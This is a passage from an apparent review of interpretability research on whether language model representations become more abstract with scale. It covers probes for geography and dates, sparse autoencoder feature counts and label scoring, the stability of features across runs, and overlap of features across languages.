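| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Every score rises with each increase in model size. The six datasets were tested on the same three models, so the results are not independent. But the trend also holds in the Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, although their scores are much lower than Llama 2's. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the gap comes from the amount of training text, since Llama 2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on about 300 billion.

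Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, used the same place names to test ten model families, including GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and BERT. Probes recovered a recognizable map of the world even from tiny models. Accuracy rose steadily with size, but size was not the only influence, since BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, was as accurate as a Pythia model three times larger.

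A larger model also gives the probe longer lists of numbers, which might help it regardless of what they mean. Godey and colleagues checked this by attaching a copy of each list to itself, and accuracy fell slightly, but a copy adds no new numbers to fit. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports a stricter check, which compressed the activations of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion to 300 numbers each. R² fell by at most 0.03, so the length of the lists explains little.

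### Whether the map is coherent

A probe can predict latitude and longitude with a high R² even if the model has no internal map. Suppose a model has one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan", and so on, but no information about where countries are. The probe can learn from its training labels to assign about 46 degrees north to the direction for France and 36 to the one for Japan, and it will then place every French town at the same point. Barenholtz calculated that predicting the average position of each place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any of the language models.

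Barenholtz also tested how much of the score could be reached without a language model. Static word vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. No layers process the name, so the vectors contain only associations between words. One set, Wikipedia2Vec, also has a vector for each Wikipedia article, so places or people that share a name get separate vectors. The table compares the static vectors with the two language models on the same items.

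| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error (km) | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static vectors of the words in the name (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
| Static vector of the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
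| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² for places and come close to Llama 2's for dates. Barenholtz acknowledges that they have an advantage because they come from the same encyclopedia as the place names, whereas a language model must work out which place a name refers to. R² also understates what the language models add, since Pythia's median error is half that of the article vectors at nearly the same R². Still, the comparison shows that much of a high score can come from associations, such as a shared language or currency, that reveal a place's country. The within-country correlations, which measure how well a probe orders places inside the same country, are low for every representation.

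Godey and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In most of the Pythia models, the probe's errors were smaller for places in countries that the training text names more often. Errors fell on every continent as models grew, but became more uneven between countries.

Leaving whole regions out of the probe's training is a more direct test of coherence. If the model's own map has the right shape, a probe trained on other countries should place an unseen country correctly. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. In models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the error was about 0.07 when the country's other places were in the training set, and rose to 0.170, 0.156 and 0.164 when the whole country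 was missing. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. This is some evidence of a map, and the results hardly change with a tenfold increase in model size.

For dates, leaving out a decade or a century reduced the probe's accuracy much less, and the larger models did better. But the data usually include periods on both sides of the missing one, so the probe only has to interpolate. Barenholtz left out larger blocks. With a whole continent missing, every representation, including those from both language models, did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. With a fifth of the historical figures missing, grouped by date of death, R² was 0.19 for Llama 2, 0.11 for Pythia and below zero for the static vectors.

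The language models seem to have something closer to a timeline than word associations provide, but their map of the world does not extend to unseen continents through a linear probe. Neither study can show whether such a map would appear in larger models, because Barenholtz tested only two models, from different families and with very different amounts of training text. Repeating the continent test on every size of Pythia would show whether larger models get the shape of the map right more often or only sort places into countries better.

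## Counting abstract features with sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can find only concepts that researchers labelled in advance. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations without labels, then examine what its features respond to. They can then count the features in models of different sizes to see whether larger models have more features, or more abstract ones. But the count also depends on the autoencoder and on how researchers match features between models, so it can jump for reasons unrelated to the language model.

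### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a score for each feature in a learned set called the dictionary. The decoder rebuilds x from the few features with the highest scores. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used this version at OpenAI:

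z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = |x − x̂|²

Each row of the matrix E scores one feature. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of k directions plus b, a learned list of numbers. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the squared error.

The triangle of concepts from the superposition example shows what k does. Suppose the dictionary contains its three directions, with A at (1, 0) and B at (−0.5, 0.87), the encoder scores along them, and b is zero. If only A is present, the autoencoder rebuilds the activations exactly with k = 1. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and each feature scores 0.5. With k = 2, the rebuilt point is (0.25, 0.43), a squared error of about 0.25. With k = 1, only one of the two features is kept, and the error is about 0.75. Training could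 remove this error by adding a fourth feature at (0.5, 0.87) for "A together with B". So an autoencoder with k = 1 tends to sort activations into types, while one with a larger k can describe each activation as a combination of concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that with k = 1 and unlimited features, an autoencoder could rebuild everything perfectly and reveal no structure.

Even very large dictionaries are incomplete. During training, many features become "dead", meaning they stop responding to any input. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without special measures, which they used to reduce the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. Yet when they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

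### How features get labels

Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so researchers usually have another language model write a short description of each feature from excerpts in which it was active. They then score the descriptions. In detection scoring, a language model uses the description to pick out, from a mixture of excerpts, those in which the feature should be active. In fuzzing, it uses the description to judge whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones that activated the feature.

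A label can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored highly because the scoring method gave more weight to covering the active cases than to excluding the inactive ones. This matters for claims about abstraction because a label that is too broad makes a narrow feature look general.

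### Abstract features in one large model

Until 2024, researchers had mostly trained sparse autoencoders on small language models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the middle layer. To keep few features active at once, they penalized the total strength of the active features rather than fixing their number. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token.

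One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature, on average, for the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Another feature responded to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Forcing this feature to a high value made the model predict an error message for correct code.

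These features activate across differences in wording, language and format, so they are abstract in the sense defined earlier. Templeton and colleagues contrast them with features from a one-layer network, many of which mostly predicted common nouns in a general context, such as biology terms after "the" in a biology text. The contrast suggests that abstraction may depend on scale, but the two models also differ in training, tuning and dictionary size. Results from a single model also cannot show the size at which such features first appear.

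### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues also found a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to contain a feature for it. An autoencoder reduces its error most by using a feature for a common concept. As a rough model, a dictionary with N working features would therefore represent only the N most common concepts. Suppose the r-th most common concept occurs once in every r tokens, similar to the pattern for word frequencies. The three dictionaries would then compare as follows.

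| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Working features | Rarest concept with its own feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | Once in 1.03 million tokens |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | Once in 11.7 million tokens |

A concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens would seem to be missing from a model if we used either of the first two dictionaries, but present in the same model if we used the third. Similarly, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

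The problem affects comparisons between model sizes however researchers set the dictionary size. If they give every model the same number of features, the dictionary describes larger models less completely, so a concept could seem to disappear as models grow. Gao and colleagues found that, with k held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features to reach the same error. If researchers instead make the dictionary proportional to the model's width, for example 64 features per dimension, Pythia with 160 million parameters would get 49,152 features and Pythia with 12 billion would get 327,680. In the rough model above, concepts with ranks between these two numbers would then seem to emerge with scale, even if both models represented them equally well.

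It helps to choose the list of concepts before counting features. Gao and colleagues collected 61 classification tasks, such as recognizing sentiment or the language of a text, and tested whether any single feature could do each one. Researchers should choose the best feature for a task on one set of examples and score it on another, as they should when choosing the best layer.

### A jump between 160 and 410 million parameters

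*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports a sharp jump in features with model size across ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Models with fewer than 200 million parameters activated less than 5% of the concepts the researchers had labelled. At 410 million parameters the share was about 95%, a rise of 92.9 percentage points in one step, and at the largest sizes it stayed above 98%. Biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics all went from 10% or less to at least 90%. Only business concepts appeared more gradually.

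The researchers gave the model 26,074 multiple-choice questions, with their possible answers, from two standard tests of general knowledge. For each question, they kept the last layer's activations at the final token. They trained an autoencoder on the 12-billion-parameter model's activations, with 512 features and k = 1, so that each question activated exactly one feature. They chose these settings because the labels scored best with them and because the questions cover only a few dozen subjects. Only 211 of the 512 features were ever active during training.

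For each feature, a language model wrote a label from ten questions that activated it. The model then judged whether the label applied to ten new questions, five that activated the feature and five that did not. The researchers kept the feature if F1 was above 0.9. F1 combines the share of activating questions that were accepted with the share of accepted questions that activated the feature. A label could pass only with no errors or with one wrongly accepted question. Ten questions give little evidence about a label, since a label that is wrong on one question in five would still pass about 24% of the time.

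Some of the labels that passed are odd, such as "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis", which counts as a chemistry concept with a perfect score. The researchers assigned features to subjects by measuring how similar each label was to the subject's name, using a program that turns phrases into lists of numbers. History got only three features, labelled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions". The measured jump in historical knowledge therefore comes from three features that are not specifically about history.

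Sawmya and colleagues did not train a dictionary on any of the smaller models. They rotated each smaller model's activations into the space of the 12-billion-parameter model and applied the large model's dictionary there. The rotation W is the one that minimizes

|XW − Y|²,

where X holds the small model's activations for all the questions and Y holds the large model's. A rotation can turn the whole set of points, but it can't stretch it or move one question relative to another. So the experiment measures whether the small model's questions lie where the large model's features expect them.

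### Missing features or poor alignment

Sawmya and colleagues used two measures to check how well the small and large models' activation spaces match. Linear CKA, which compares the overall structure of the activations, was at least 0.90 for every model. The second measure is more local. It takes the cosine between the activations for every pair of questions in each model, then correlates the small model's cosines with the large model's. A value of 1 means that questions close together in one model are also close together in the other. This correlation was 0.34 for the smallest model, rose sharply from 410 million parameters onwards, and exceeded 0.95 from 2.8 billion.

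Features and local geometry therefore improve at about the same point, so the experiment can't separate them. A rotation leaves the cosines between questions unchanged, so a low correlation means that no rotation could have lined up the two models' questions. The dictionary would fail to find the concepts whether the small models lack them or arrange them differently. Linear CKA doesn't settle which is true, because it depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, and a few such directions can agree while the neighbourhoods differ.

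Keeping only one feature per question can also make a gradual improvement look like a jump. Suppose a question's correct feature scores 0.34, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.8 in four successively larger models, while a generic feature always scores 0.5. The generic feature is kept in the two smaller models and the correct feature in the two larger ones. If most subjects have similar scores, the share of active concepts will go from almost none to almost all in one step, even though the correct features' scores rise gradually.

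Two other results in the same paper suggest that the measure is sensitive to how a model arranges its representations. The researchers followed the 12-billion-parameter model through its training, again using the dictionary from the finished model. The share of active concepts fell by 31.8 points between 20,000 and 30,000 steps and rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000. The model is unlikely to have lost a third of its subjects and then relearned them, and Sawmya and colleagues suggest that it may have reorganized its representations. They also found that most subject features were active in the first three layers, almost silent in the middle ones and active again at the end. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so the middle layers must still carry the information from which the last layer derives the subject, even though the features there are mostly silent.

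Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by distorting the activations of the 12-billion-parameter model, which certainly has the features, until the correlation of cosines fell to the level of the 160-million-parameter model. If the share of active concepts then dropped below 5%, poor alignment alone could produce the jump. If most features stayed active, the jump would be better evidence that the smaller model lacks them.

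A second experiment would avoid alignment. The questions already have subject labels, so researchers could train a probe on each model's own activations to distinguish subjects such as physics and law. A probe that worked almost as well at 160 million parameters as at 410 million would refute the claim that the smaller model lacks the concepts. Researchers would also need a wording classifier like Garg's for comparison, because a word like "velocity" can identify a physics question by itself. For now, the result shows that small Pythia models arrange these questions differently from the largest one, but not that the knowledge first appears at 410 million parameters.

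### Random networks also get good labels

A larger model may also seem to have more interpretable features because of how researchers score labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. As a control, they gave each token fresh random numbers every time it occurred, so it had no consistent representation.

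In the largest model, the label scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest, the random copies scored noticeably lower than the trained network. Scores rose with model size in both the trained and the random networks. Heap and colleagues suggest this happens because dictionaries grow with the model, so their features become more specific and easier to describe. A study that measured only label scores in trained models would find that features become more interpretable with scale, even though random networks show the same trend.

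A random network can do this because it still gives each word a consistent position, and the dictionary can find features that respond to single words. The label "the word 'bank'" is then accurate. Heap and colleagues therefore looked for a measure of abstractness as well as a measure of label quality. They used the entropy of the tokens that activate a feature:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on each token, and the sum runs over all tokens. A feature that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0 bits. One that responds equally to "small", "tiny", "little" and "petite" has 2 bits, and one that spreads evenly over 32 tokens has 5.

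In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, so later features depended less on a particular word. In the random copies, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way. This is a promising sign that training produces features that label scores cannot distinguish from simple word detectors. But high entropy does not prove that a feature is abstract. The control, whose features respond to noise, also had high entropy, and so would a feature that responded to both free radicals and psychoanalysis.

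Heap and colleagues' conclusion about entropy concerns layers, not model size. To test a claim about scale, researchers would need to measure the difference in entropy between each trained model and its random copy at the same relative depth. They could then check, as with the truth signal, whether this difference grows smoothly with size or is close to zero below some size.

### Dictionaries that differ from run to run

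A feature can also be missing from a dictionary by chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features each on the same layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. They used the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired each feature with its best counterpart in the other dictionary and counted the two as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in no other.

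With a dictionary of 131,000 features for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 30% of features were shared between training runs. This fraction fell as dictionaries grew, so it will tend to be lower in larger models when researchers also use larger dictionaries for them. Some of the unshared features had accurate labels, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States court cases, so an accurate label does not show that another run would find the same feature.

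The severity of the problem depends on the training method and the amount of data. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to prioritize consistent features, reports an average correlation of about 0.80 between matched features from different runs of carefully trained top-k autoencoders. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the share of features with a strict match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction error came close to its final level much sooner, so a low error doesn't mean that the features are reproducible.

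*The Birth of Knowledge* trained its dictionary on at most 26,074 activations, about 51 for each of its 512 features. Ghosh and colleagues' smallest run had about 300 tokens per feature. With so little data, another run on the same questions might have produced a different set of concepts, so it would be worth checking whether the jump still appears when the training is repeated.

Broad features reappear more reliably across runs than narrow ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, partly because the dictionaries were half the size and the matching rule was looser. Most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

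| | Stable features (in at least 95% of runs) | Unstable features (in at most 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that activate them | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Labels that mention a phrase | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Labels that mention a substring | 11.3% | 38.9% |

The stable features more often stood for phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings, while the unstable ones tended to respond to punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words. Removing stable features also damaged the model's predictions far more. This helps studies of abstraction, because the features of most interest are the ones most likely to recur. But stable features also appear more often in the text, so a feature for a rare abstract concept may be no more likely to recur than one for a fragment of a word.

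Training more dictionaries can still miss a rare feature. If a feature appears in at most 5% of runs, ten further runs will all miss it at least about 60% of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features did not recur individually, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace of activation space in every run. Before reporting that a small model lacks a feature, researchers can therefore check whether a combination of the model's other features covers the same direction.

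### Two model sizes followed through training

In *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues studied the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, the sizes on either side of the jump. They trained separate dictionaries on four layers of each model at seven points during training, so their results don't depend on rotating one model into another. They matched features over training by comparing which tokens activated them.

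| | 160 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Active features at the end of training | 2,408 | 4,114 |
| Persistent features | 51 | 49 |
| Persistent features present by step 1,000 (of 143,000) | 73% | 59% |
| Increase in prediction error after removing all persistent features (nats) | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Increase after removing as many narrow features (nats) | −0.01 | 0.24 |

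A persistent feature is one that stayed stable through at least four of the six measurements after the start of training. Both models had about fifty of them, and most were in place after less than 1% of training, when the smaller model still predicted text badly. Roughly a third were already weakly active before any training. Removing them did more damage than removing narrow features, especially in the smaller model. (A nat is a unit of prediction error, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

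The number of active features grew by 71%, but the dictionaries also grew by a third, so part of that increase may come from the autoencoders. None of these figures comes close to a change from 5% to 95%. The comparison with *The Birth of Knowledge* is indirect, because Stecher and colleagues counted only features active on at least 0.5% of tokens and did not look for academic subjects. A model could learn a lot of chemistry without changing this count.

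Their results also show why counting labelled features can mislead. In the smaller model, removing all 32 persistent features with clear labels, such as words that open a sentence or introduce a contrast, had almost no effect (0.001 nats). The 19 with poor labels, many of which responded to broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, accounted for the whole effect (0.91 nats). A count of well-labelled features can therefore rise with model size without revealing much about what the model relies on.

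### One dictionary for several models

A dictionary that several models share would avoid many of these problems. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built one for four models of about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is meant to stand for the same concept in all four.

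All the models read the same text. Since their tokenizers differ, the researchers first cut the text into stretches that end at the same place in every model. Each encoder then scores all the features, and the autoencoder selects a common set:

selected features = TopK(Σ aₘ / |aₘ|)

Here aₘ is the list of scores from model m. Dividing aₘ by its length prevents the model with the largest activations from dominating the choice of features. During training, each decoder must rebuild its own model's activations and those of the other models from their scores. Half the time, one randomly chosen model selects the features alone, so that researchers can later use the dictionary with one model at a time.

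The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as separate dictionaries did. Its features' activations were 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as those of features the researchers matched afterwards across separate dictionaries. Feature labels written for one model usually suited the others. The features' effects on outputs were less similar across models, so a feature with the same meaning may play different roles in different models.

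Ognev and colleagues also attached new models to the finished dictionary by training only an encoder and a decoder for each. For these held-out models, the shared dictionary reached on average 98% of the quality of a dictionary trained for that model alone. They tested only models of about 1 to 2 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether one dictionary would fit both a model with 70 million parameters and one with 12 billion.

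The Pythia family would be a natural place to find out. With a dictionary shared by all ten sizes, researchers could ask how many models use each feature. Ognev and colleagues calculate this as

(Σ nₘ)² / Σ nₘ²,

where nₘ is the number of tokens for which model m selects the feature. The result would be 10 for a feature that all ten models use equally and 6 for one that only the six largest do. If the jump at 410 million parameters is real, many subject features should have values near 6. If small models have the same concepts in a different arrangement, most values should be closer to 10, because each model's encoder can learn its own arrangement.

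Such a test would need a control. Training rewards the models for selecting the same features, so the encoder for a small model might learn to select "physics" whenever it detects the word "velocity". Researchers could attach random-weight copies of the small models to the same dictionary and count a feature as present only if the trained model selects it more accurately than its random copy.

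## Measuring how far representations are shared between languages

Translation is a good test of abstraction because it changes almost every word of a text but keeps the meaning. Researchers can make test cases by translating ordinary paragraphs, without deciding in advance which concepts to look for. If a model's features respond to meaning, many of the same features should be active for a paragraph and for its French or Chinese translation.

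### The overlap measure

Let A be the set of features that are active for a text and B the set that are active for its translation. The overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two texts each activate 1,000 features and share 300 of them, together they activate 1,000 + 1,000 − 300 = 1,700 distinct features, so the overlap is 300/1,700, or about 18%.

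| Features in common | Features active in either text | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| 300 | 1,700 | 18% |
| 500 | 1,500 | 33% |
| 800 | 1,200 | 67% |

The overlap rises faster than the number of common features. An overlap of 35% is about double one of 18%, but it requires only 1.7 times as many common features, or about 520.

An overlap of 18% means little without a baseline, because some features are active for almost any text. A feature might respond to the end of a sentence, for example. If 200 of the 1,000 features are of this kind, two paragraphs on unrelated subjects already have an overlap of at least 200/1,800, or 11%, and only 100 of the 300 common features could reflect what the paragraph is about. Chance adds to the baseline too. If each text activated n features at random from a dictionary of N, the expected overlap would be about

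n / (2N − n).

With n = 1,000, this is 5% for a dictionary of 10,000 features and 14% for one of 4,000. Researchers therefore need to measure the overlap between unrelated paragraphs separately for each model, layer and pair of languages.

The baseline doesn't remove all overlap unrelated to abstraction. An English paragraph about Paris in 1889 and its French translation both contain "Paris", "1889" and similarly spelled words, which two unrelated paragraphs usually don't share. English and Chinese texts share much less spelling, so overlap between them is better evidence of shared meaning.

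The measure also gives lower scores to pairs of texts that activate different numbers of features. If the tokenizer splits Chinese into many small pieces, a Chinese paragraph might activate 2,000 features and the English version 1,000. The overlap could then be at most 50%, even if every feature active in English were also active in Chinese.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model

The best-known evidence that sharing increases with size comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. The researchers collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. They calculated how much these features overlapped for each pair of languages at each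 layer, using unrelated paragraphs as the baseline. The features came from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a layer's neurons instead of reconstructing the activations it reads.

Overlap was highest in the middle layers. Features near the beginning and end of the network were mostly specific to one language, probably because the first layers assemble words from tokens and the last ones choose the next token, and both tasks depend on the language. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was especially clear between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese. Neither pair shares a script, so similar spelling is unlikely to explain the gain.

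Anthropic's accompanying announcement, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the smaller model. Anthropic interpreted this as further evidence of "conceptual universality", an abstract space in which a model can process meanings before translating them into a particular language.

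The size of the change that "twice" describes depends on the calculation. Suppose the overlap was 18% in the smaller model and 35% in the larger one, with a baseline of 10% in both. The overlap would have roughly doubled, but the number of shared features would have risen by a factor of 1.7, and the overlap above the baseline would have more than tripled.

The comparison also covers only two models, too few to rule out chance or to show whether sharing rises gradually with size. Anthropic gave no parameter count for either. The models may differ in training text, including the amount of Chinese, and in later tuning. Each model had a separately trained dictionary, so some of the difference could come from the dictionaries.

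A later experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) found that overlap between translations also increases with the length of the text. One explanation is that longer texts accumulate stray activations unrelated to meaning. Another is that the model understands a passage better as it reads more of it, and represents that understanding the same way in each language.

To choose between these, the team compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. These sentences are about equally long on average, but the model has more context for the last one. Overlap was usually higher for the last sentence, as the second explanation predicts. For unrelated paragraphs it was usually lower, so the extra overlap in matching paragraphs didn't come from features that are active in any late sentence. The team asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. Still, the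 results show that researchers should compare models on texts of the same length, and that no single percentage describes how much a model shares between languages.

### Swapping parts of "the opposite of small"

Overlap shows that the same features are active, but not that they affect the output in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues examined this in one example by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used the transcoder to trace which features contributed to each answer. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were among the most influential for all three. The three computations were therefore similar but not identical.

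They then tried to change one part of the computation at a time:

- To change the operation, they suppressed the features for antonyms and activated features for synonyms, which they had found with an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- To change the word, they replaced features for smallness with features for heat, again taken from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
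- To change the language, they replaced the early features that detect the language of the prompt. The model gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

Since features found in English had the intended effect in French and Chinese, the model must use at least some common machinery for all three. However, the synonym swap used features at six times their normal strength and began to work only at about four times, so the model was in a state it would not normally reach. Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes. The swaps show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can compute in a way that is partly independent of language, but the researchers ran them on only that model, so they did not test whether a smaller one does the same.

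### Shared features at 178 million parameters

Much smaller models also have features that respond to several languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, depending on the model, and at 20% all five languages had equal shares. They trained a transcoder for each model on equal amounts of activations from each language.

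To measure how multilingual a feature was, they calculated entropy, as Heap and colleagues had done for tokens, but over languages:

H = −Σ p log p / log 5

Here p is a given language's share of the texts that activate the feature. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, one that responds equally to French and German scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1.

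In all the 12-layer models, the score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The curves were similar for the balanced mixture and the mixture with 90% English, so the pattern does not depend on a particular mix of languages.

A second set of models had 4 layers and about 68 million parameters, and were trained on simple children's stories translated into the same five languages. Their scores were about the same in every layer. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern seen in the larger models may require a minimum model size. This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding a threshold, but the smaller models also had a third as many layers and much simpler training text. Similar scores across layers also don't rule out shared features, which could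 be present throughout the model. To test for a threshold, researchers could train 12-layer models of different widths on the same web text, then compare their scores with those of copies with random weights.

### How sharing develops during training

Models share more representations between languages as they train, even though their size stays the same. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, tracked this in BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models. For each of 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy", they collected English sentences with and without that sense and used a translation program to produce versions in the other languages. For each sense and language, they ranked the model's neurons by how reliably each was active for sentences with that sense and inactive for the rest, and kept the top 500.

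In BLOOM with 560 million parameters, any two languages shared about 83 of their top 500 neurons for a sense by the end of training, an overlap of about 9% by the measure above. Two random sets of 500 would share only two or three, because the model has roughly 100,000 of these neurons. The match between languages was weak after 1,000 training steps, much stronger by step 100,000, and changed little after that. It was strongest in the middle layers.

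A probe that predicted a text's language from the model's activations gave matching results. Early in training, it was accurate at every layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer, and accuracy declined again through the middle layers before recovering near the output. The middle layers had therefore lost some of the information that distinguishes languages.

Riemenschneider and Frank also set the top 500 neurons for a sense to the values they usually have when that sense is present, then had the model generate text without a prompt. At step 10,000, setting the "earthquake" neurons identified from Spanish text made the model write about earthquakes in Spanish. At step 400,000, the same procedure produced text about earthquakes mostly in English.

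The 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM showed the same pattern. Riemenschneider and Frank present this as a replication and don't conclude that either size shares more. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained a single dictionary on several stages of a model's training at once to follow each feature from one stage to the next. In their models of about 1 billion parameters, features tied to a token or a language gradually became more universal.

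Riemenschneider and Frank explain the trend by compression. A model with limited capacity can't keep a separate concept of a house for every language, so training pushes it towards a common one. Other things being equal, a larger model should therefore share less, because it has more room for separate representations, but Anthropic found the opposite. The explanation and the result could both be right if larger models also learn from much more text, so that their capacity is at least as limited relative to what they have to learn. Sharing may also help a model regardless of its capacity, since a fact learned in English then helps it predict French. Training models of several sizes on the same text would separate the effects of capacity and data.

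There is also disagreement about whether separate representations come first. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) examined 26 stages in the training of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on European languages. They gave it word-translation tasks and replaced some of its activations. For example, while the model translated the Spanish word for "skirt" into Chinese, they could insert activations for "mill", averaged over translations between other languages, such as French to Russian and Polish to Finnish. If the model then wrote the Chinese word for "mill", the inserted activations must have represented the concept in a form the model could use to produce Chinese.

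For most language pairs, even early in training, the model produced the inserted word at least as accurately as it translated that word normally. Körner and colleagues conclude that a shared concept space forms early and that training then refines it, with little sign of an earlier stage when each language had its own. The BLOOM results seem to contradict this, but Riemenschneider and Frank counted individual neurons, while Körner and colleagues moved whole lists of activations. As the sentiment experiments showed, a model can have a direction for a concept without a neuron for it. Languages could therefore share directions early on, and individual neurons might line up with them later.

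Körner and colleagues also checked the answers by hand and found that some of the apparent improvement came from the inserted activations helping the model select a sense of an ambiguous word. For example, the French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model by itself could choose "avocado", but averaging over several languages ruled out that meaning, because other languages have separate words for the two. The automatic score counted this as better translation.

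### Whether models think in English

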